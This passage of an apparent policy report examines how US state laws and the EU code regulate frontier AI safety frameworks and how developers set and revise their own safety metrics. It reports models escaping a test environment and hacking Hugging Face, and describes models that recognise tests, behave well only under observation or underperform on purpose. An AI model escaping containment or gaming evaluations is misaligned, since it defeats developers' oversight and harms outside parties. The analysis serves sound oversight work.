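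2. **What did the documents cost?** There seems to be no total. M-25-21 asks for the direct costs and expected savings of each high-impact tool but not for the cost of complying with the memo. Skilled staff are probably the main constraint. Brookings found that the government had posted only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026.

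3. **How many metrics were there, and were they valid?** The rules have so far produced far more lists and descriptions of safeguards than metrics. The Pentagon had to set metrics but was still developing them two years late, and civilian agencies can use qualitative analysis instead. The most widely quoted number, the count of AI uses, depends heavily on what each agency chooses to list.

4. **Did decisions change?** Yes, in some agencies. Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short, NASA said it had removed such uses, and VA took four tools out of use. These changes came within weeks of a deadline, which makes it likely that the rule caused at least some of them. The threat of losing a tool seems to have moved agencies more than a duty to report on it. It also gave them a reason to change labels, and a few did so without explanation.

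5. **Did outcomes improve?** Nobody can tell yet. The updated inventories record whether an agency has tested a tool or offers an appeal, but not how often the tool contributes to a wrong diagnosis or an unjustified denial of benefits. Agencies would need to collect those figures both before and after they add the safeguards.

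## Safety frameworks required of frontier AI developers

Federal agencies decide which of their AI uses count as high-impact. The companies that build the most capable models have even more discretion, because they write the safety frameworks that the law makes them follow. California has required these frameworks since January 2026. New York will require them from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028, and the European Union's code of practice contains a similar provision. None of these regimes specifies which test a developer should run or what score is too dangerous.

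### What California requires

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include:

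- the capability thresholds it uses, meaning the levels of model ability that could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies once it has assessed a model against them
- its use of outside assessors
- its protection of unreleased models against theft
- its handling of risks from models it uses only inside the company

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

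These figures determine which companies and dangers the law covers. They don't measure how safe a model is. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and how to test for them.

SB 53 creates four main streams of documents.

| Document | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed at least once a year, with material changes published and justified within 30 days | The public |
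| Transparency report on a model | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

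In its transparency report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions.

The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports. It can pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, and from January 2027 it must produce an anonymised yearly summary. It cannot fine anyone; only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 gives neither office the power to stop a model's release. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a basic report on each model, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

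SB 53 is stricter than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, because a developer's framework is public and breaking it is a violation. But these rules also give developers a reason to promise little. One developer might pledge to withhold any model that scores above 50 percent on a named test, while another pledges to consider suitable safeguards for highly capable models. Both have described their approach to thresholds, but an outsider could easily detect a breach of only the first pledge.

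An earlier draft of the bill left developers less room to be vague. It required them to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to hire independent auditors every year from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). The legislature dropped the audits and required only a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

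### How New York's law differs

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law rather than adding more precise metrics. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that third-party audits had been dropped from the bill before it passed.

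New York and California require frameworks that cover the same ten topics, but the two laws are worded differently. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks as identical. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. A court could read New York's wording as requiring more. A developer that publishes one document for both states would then have to write it to New York's standard.

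New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for the details that the statute leaves out. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53. Developers pay for the New York office in proportionate shares, which should protect it from some of the staffing problems that weakened New York City's enforcement of its hiring-algorithm law.

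### The audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed as Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), copies California's ten topics and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Both duties begin on January 1, 2028.

The auditor must have experience with people who are technical experts in frontier model safety. It gets access to unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's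 emergency management agency.

Since the law requires a developer to comply with its own framework, the auditor has to check whether it did. A similar independent check exposed the false waiting times at the Phoenix veterans' hospital. However, the Act does not require the auditor to judge the quality of the framework, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass every year.

Illinois prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. These rules address part of the conflict of interest in New York City's hiring audits. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year has some reason to be lenient.

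Auditors will also have little to guide them. The Act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these come from financial auditing, where accountants have had a long time to agree on what to check. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act does not define the "internal controls" that auditors must assess. Outsiders may get more use from a smaller provision, which requires developers to publish their summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format. This would save researchers some of the work of collecting data by hand, as they did with New York City's hiring audits.

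### The European code

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show compliance. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers can use other appropriate methods instead (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, at the time called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

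The chapter is more specific about metrics than the state laws are. It lists four risks for developers to assess: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers generally have to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, but they choose the tests and decide where each tier begins.

Developers send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model or order a recall. These powers are much stronger than those of the American states. A company can easily pay a $1 million fine, but a recall could force it to withdraw a whole product.

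The table compares the four regimes.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a safety metric? | No | No, though the state office can add reporting rules | No | No, but asks for measurable risk tiers |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Separate EU rules for serious incidents |
| Yearly compliance audit | None | None | Yes, from 2028 | None comparable to Illinois's |
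| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Set by the AI Act, not the code |

*New York and Illinois count the 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.*

The regimes overlap enough for a developer to write one document for several of them. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a public document focused on specific regulatory obligations. The framework follows the European structure, including the four risks, and OpenAI also uses it for California. One of the four, harmful manipulation, is not listed as a catastrophic risk in SB 53. The law requires a developer to comply with its own framework, but it defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so it is unclear whether California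 could enforce OpenAI's promises about manipulation.

### Two accusations against OpenAI

The public evidence from SB 53's first year is mostly about OpenAI and comes mostly from one critic, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies.

In February 2026, the Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking the law, over the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was about when OpenAI's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for extra safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the policy but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

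OpenAI clarified the policy in the safety report that accompanied the model, so it interpreted its own rule when the rule might have constrained it, although that reading may have been what it meant all along. Agencies did much the same when they decided that a tool was not the "principal basis" for a decision. SB 53 excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what an ambiguous promise required.

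The second accusation is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, committed the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of the four categories. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no such tiers in the safety reports for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year.

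OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber risk, so it was not hiding that risk. But according to the Midas Project, the framework contains no assessment of loss of control, so those tests could not replace the missing tier.

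OpenAI might have broken the law in two ways. If it never assigned the tiers, it may have failed to comply with its own framework. If it assigned them but did not disclose them, its transparency reports may have left out results they should have summarised. OpenAI could answer that its other evaluations served the same purpose under a different name. Nobody seems to have tested these arguments in court, and there is no public sign that the attorney general has acted on either accusation, though a confidential investigation could be under way.

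The dispute shows that a specific framework makes a developer easier to check. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are." He could make his second accusation because OpenAI had promised a number from one to three in four named categories. He would have had nothing specific to check if a developer had promised only to assess risks appropriately.

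### A hack that the law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. The models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident closely resembled the danger that SB 53's supporters had in mind, but *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover it.

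The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

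If a model breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident does not meet the first or third part. It also seems not to meet the second unless the damage exceeds $1 billion. Only the fourth part can cover a near miss, and it requires deception. A model that escapes through a hole in its containment may not have deceived anyone.

New York and Illinois use the same four-part definition. Their 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies only to incidents that developers have to report. The Coast Guard dealt with a similar problem by counting lesser accidents instead of disasters. New York's office may be able to do the same through its power to consider additional reporting requirements.

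California may have had some information. A large developer must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, and it could mention an escape in a summary. But these summaries are confidential, and the developer decides what goes into the assessments.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Pho reports that Wiener considers the narrower approach of SB 53 a mistake. OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). So within eight months, the law's author and one of the companies it regulates agreed that it did too little.

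### Do public commitments bind developers?

Supporters of these laws argue that they turn voluntary promises into duties. Before SB 53, a developer could ignore its own framework at no legal risk. For example, Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that in August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

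Under SB 53, the attorney general could now take such a case to court, which is an improvement, but xAI could still offer the same explanation there. It could also change the threshold, since the law lets developers loosen their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law may therefore do more to make developers explain themselves than to hold them to a fixed standard.

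Developers also have some control over when they must report. They must issue a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" model, and their frameworks must explain how they decide which modifications are substantial. Model Republic describes a week in which Google's users appear to have had access to an unannounced model while the company pointed to an evaluation of its predecessor. The outcome of a dispute like this would depend partly on Google's own definition of a substantial modification.

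The fines are unlikely to settle such disputes. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover ($500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day). If a developer saw a 10 percent chance of having to pay it, the expected cost would be $100,000. Bad publicity probably worries developers more, and the prospect of a stricter law might too.

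A more modest case for SB 53 is that it produces evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that lawmakers face a dilemma: regulating too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies a way to verify what they disclose. The report accepts that the law is only a first step and says California still needs better ways to evaluate models, more information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research.

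The report's contributors know the subject well, but some have since joined organisations with a stake in it. One writer has moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser to OpenAI. Their argument doesn't depend on those jobs, though it supports the "trust" half of the approach better than the "verify" half. California has no audits, and its emergency office receives summaries from the companies it is supposed to check.

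Supporters also hope the public will be able to compare developers. The legislature declared "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" necessary because developers' voluntary reports were too inconsistent. But SB 53 standardises only the list of topics. If one developer reports three tiers of cyber risk and another reports the share of hacking tasks its model completed, a reader can't tell which model is more dangerous. PART scores were hard to compare between departments even though OMB used a single questionnaire.

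Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois copied most of it, including its definition of an incident. The Hugging Face hack later showed how narrow that definition was.

### Federal proposals for safety metrics

Congress could fill the gap by having a federal body define how to measure AI safety. The American Leadership in AI Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced in April 2026, is the bill that comes closest to this. It would write a Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement. According to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, the center would define technical metrics for AI safety and standardise how public and private bodies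 test AI by attacking it.

The bill's text is weaker than this summary. Bill Sponsor's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), the bill as introduced, would have the center research measurement to support voluntary standards. The center could evaluate AI systems' capabilities, but it could not make any company share data. No federal, state or local agency could use what a company did share to regulate that company. The bill authorises $10 million for the center in fiscal year 2027, and this section of the bill would expire after six years.

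The bill's one duty to report metrics applies to the center that studies AI safety, not to developers. Every year the center would have to describe to Congress the "goals, priorities, and metrics" by which it judges its own activities, which amounts to a small version of GPRA.

Voluntary standards could still matter because of the state laws. All three states require developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices. If the center published a respected test of, for example, whether a model can help with biological weapons, a developer that ignored it would have to account for that publicly. Auditors in Illinois would also have a better standard to apply. Any such effect would be slow, and it depends on the center producing standards specific enough to check.

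OpenAI has published a blueprint for federal rules that would require evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that these requirements rest on methods that do not exist yet. There are no agreed metrics for loss of control or for AI that improves itself, and there is no body of certified assessors. The institute expects developing these to take several years. Congress gave agencies seven years to prepare their first annual reports under GPRA. AI developers release new models every few months, so on that schedule they would release many models before the first reports were due.

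### The answers for frontier developers

1. **Did developers produce the documents on time?** OpenAI published the framework it uses for SB 53 in May, more than four months after the law took effect, although it already had an older policy. California keeps no public list of the developers it covers, so it is hard to say who is missing. New York and Illinois will publish lists of large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which should make silence easier to interpret than it was under New York City's hiring law.

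2. **What did the documents cost?** No total seems to exist. Much of the work probably falls to the specialists who test the models, and time they spend describing safeguards is time they can't spend improving them. If developers were already writing frameworks voluntarily, as the California legislature found, the extra cost may be small.

3. **How many metrics were there, and were they valid?** The states prescribe none. Developers set their own, and no state body has to check whether these track the danger. Even the auditors in Illinois will only have to check compliance.

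4. **Did decisions change?** There seems to be no public case of a developer delaying or changing a model because of SB 53. OpenAI asked for a stronger law after the hack, not after a report the law required.

5. **Did outcomes improve?** It is too early to tell, and California's first summary of incidents, due from January 2027, may not help much. Under the current definition, the count could be zero in a year when models repeatedly escaped their developers' control. A count of nuclear thefts had the same flaw as a metric for PART.

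## How AI developers use their own safety metrics

State laws let AI developers choose their own safety metrics, so a metric can make AI safer only if the developer acts on it. GAO tested whether federal agencies acted on their metrics by surveying managers about how they used them. Nobody seems to have run a similar survey of AI developers. It is still possible to look for decisions that a metric changed, because developers have published their policies and two of them paused some of their work for safety reasons in 2026.

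### From a test to a safeguard

A capability threshold is the condition in an if-then rule. The developer describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests whether the model has it, and adds safeguards if it does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one of the best-documented sets of such rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The safeguards include classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) and extra protection against model theft. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers.

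It is hard to judge from a test score whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the threshold describes what people could do with the model in real life. A model might answer 90 percent of a set of biology questions correctly and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. The policy sets no score at which a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's experts weigh the evidence, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision.

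The threshold for AI that automates AI research is closer to a metric. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and doubling the speed would raise it to 9 × 9 = 81 times.

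In July 2026 Anthropic clarified how its threshold applies when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. If AI tools double the pace of progress but a shortage of computing power halves it, the overall pace stays the same, so the second test is not met. Anthropic reasons that progress may then continue at its old rate, whereas the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. The choice is defensible, but it means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

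### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023. The table shows the changes that most affected its tests and commitments.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Tied safeguards to a series of AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced tests named in advance with an overall argument that a model is far enough from a threshold |
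| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped a commitment to define the next level's tests before reaching that level |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the range of insiders that the third level's security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold twice and one weapons threshold once, and gave an oversight trust the power to request outside reviews |

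The policy changed at least one important decision. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the third level of safeguards, which mainly protects against chemical and biological weapons. In its own review, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to develop better classifiers.

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it added the safeguards as a precaution in cases like this.

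That is a sensible way to use an imperfect metric. PART had a similar rule, under which OMB labelled programs that lacked acceptable evidence "results not demonstrated". Under Anthropic's version, the developer has to add safeguards unless it can show that they are unnecessary.

The timing of version 2.2 is less reassuring, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month it first had to meet it. Anthropic explained that the threats in question did not depend much on employees stealing a model. That may well be right, but an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would have made the change if the stricter standard had been easy to meet.

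The biggest change to Anthropic's policy came in version 3.0. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the old policy as including a commitment to pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic firmly promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the model is safe, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it has to catch up with them. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause.

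Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy is that a pause by one company could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. It also found that it could meet the third level of safeguards but might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. For example, the research organisation RAND said in a report that its top standard for protecting models from theft was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but it chose to change the policy openly instead.

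Openness makes the change easier to criticise, but the sequence resembles what happened under the factory and hiring laws, when firms took the steps they could afford and avoided the rest. Anthropic kept the commitments it could meet at a reasonable cost and rewrote the expensive ones before they fell due. Its policy remains voluntary because it handles its legal duties in separate documents. A voluntary threshold is likely to be weakest when it would cost the developer most.

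Version 3.0 also introduced a roadmap of public goals, some of which are easy to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal that by January 1, 2027 it would find weaknesses in its classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met the goal in October. This metric is better than most because it has a deadline and an outside group for comparison, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result.

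Outside review is still limited. Anthropic must commission a review of its risk report if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or if the oversight trust requests one. A review that the trust requests can stay private. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review for which it had unusually deep access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that there were redactions and give its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check how it reached those conclusions.

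### What prompted the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced four pauses or delays between August and November 2026. No public evidence shows that a numerical threshold triggered any of them.

| Date | Developer | What it paused | What prompted the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Probably an incident |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An incident |
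| Announced November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Judgement |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Judgement |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good answers or actions.

The September pause has the clearest cause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. So the incident, rather than a metric, prompted the decision, and it also led to a new metric.

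The cause of the August pause is less certain. Axios reported the pause in an August 2026 article about OpenAI's plan to rewrite its safety rules. The most likely cause is that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, because the pause came a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed the hack.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay in pretraining. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI is advancing so fast that developers need to slow down enough to steer safely, though he considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic also paused general releases of advanced models because it wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic said it would resume them when its filters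 against misuse improved, but it does not seem to have published a score that the filters must reach.

Metrics may have influenced these decisions privately. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had given figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. All three are relevant to whether it should slow down. Reputation may have mattered too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates and that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

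The length of a pause is also a poor measure of its effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In GPRA's terms, the six-week delay is an output and the two to three days are an estimated outcome.

### Why tests wear out

Developers have good reason to rely on judgement, because AI tests soon stop being informative. When Tier 4, the hardest tier of the research group Epoch AI's FrontierMath mathematics test, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

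A saturated test can no longer distinguish between strong models. If one model scores 97.6 percent and a much better one scores 99 percent, the 1.4-point gap barely indicates how much better the second model is. A test can also be too hard to be useful, since two models that both score zero may differ greatly. Tests are most informative when scores fall between these extremes, and FrontierMath Tier 4 went from too hard to saturated in 14 months.

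Errors in a test can limit the highest score a model can realistically get. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four possible answers per question, guessing earns about 25 percent. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best score rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 86.4 percent in 2023, but that GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 percent without cheating. Developers have since stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

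When developers replace a worn-out test, one year's results become hard to compare with the next, as happened with GPRA's reports. A partial solution is to combine many tests on one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains a method for doing this, which Anthropic has used in its evaluations. The method uses the pattern of scores to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's capability. Two models that took different tests can then be compared, as long as other models' scores link the tests. But the index still needs some tests that are hard for the best models.

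METR measures progress by the length of tasks instead. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026, METR reported that this horizon had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. The report's title says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

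At that rate, the horizon doubles 3.3 times a year, growing about tenfold. If the trend continued, by late 2027 testers would need tasks that each take around 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Someone has to design these tasks, and skilled people have to do them or estimate how long they would take. By the time they finish, another generation of models may have arrived, as happened with Anthropic's laboratory trial.

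### When a model can tell it is being tested

A test is useful only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in ordinary use. If the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, it may behave well only during tests.

Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 10 percent of relevant situations in ordinary use. It recognises 90 percent of tests as tests and obeys the rule in all of those. In the rest, it behaves as usual and breaks the rule 10 percent of the time, so testers see violations in 1 percent of all tests. If the developer's limit is 5 percent, the model passes even though its violation rate in ordinary use is twice the limit.

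Running more tests won't correct the error, because it doesn't come from a small sample. The measured rate will only settle closer to 1 percent. Tests of ability can also be inaccurate, since a model might do badly on purpose if a high score would lead to restrictions. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, but testers can no longer assume that it does.

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". The company plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development and search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. This should help, because records of real work do not rely on a model being fooled by a test. Inspectors at the Phoenix veterans' hospital did something similar when they checked a sample of real appointments. But Anthropic also warns that AI systems may do much of the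 analysis behind future risk assessments, in which case the evidence could be suspect.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a metric that does not depend on a list of problems. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Text consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point the model gives a probability, p, to every possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

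loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.25, its loss is −ln(0.25) = 1.386 and its perplexity is e^1.386 = 4. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI publishes the loss, also called log-perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last two columns below convert them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

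| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki also expects models in the next range to be better at recognising tests, so existing safety checks would become less reliable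 as developers approached the limit.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But it is hard to say where a perplexity limit should go, because nobody knows in advance which abilities a model will have at a given score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

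### Kaplan's objections and the replies

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but gave three reasons why loss is a weak basis for a limit.

Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives two examples from Kaplan. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

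Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer could train a model so that its loss looks worse without making it less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so one such token in the test makes its perplexity infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

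Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. OMB's cost metric for Job Corps was similarly flawed because programs could improve the figure by giving trainees less training.

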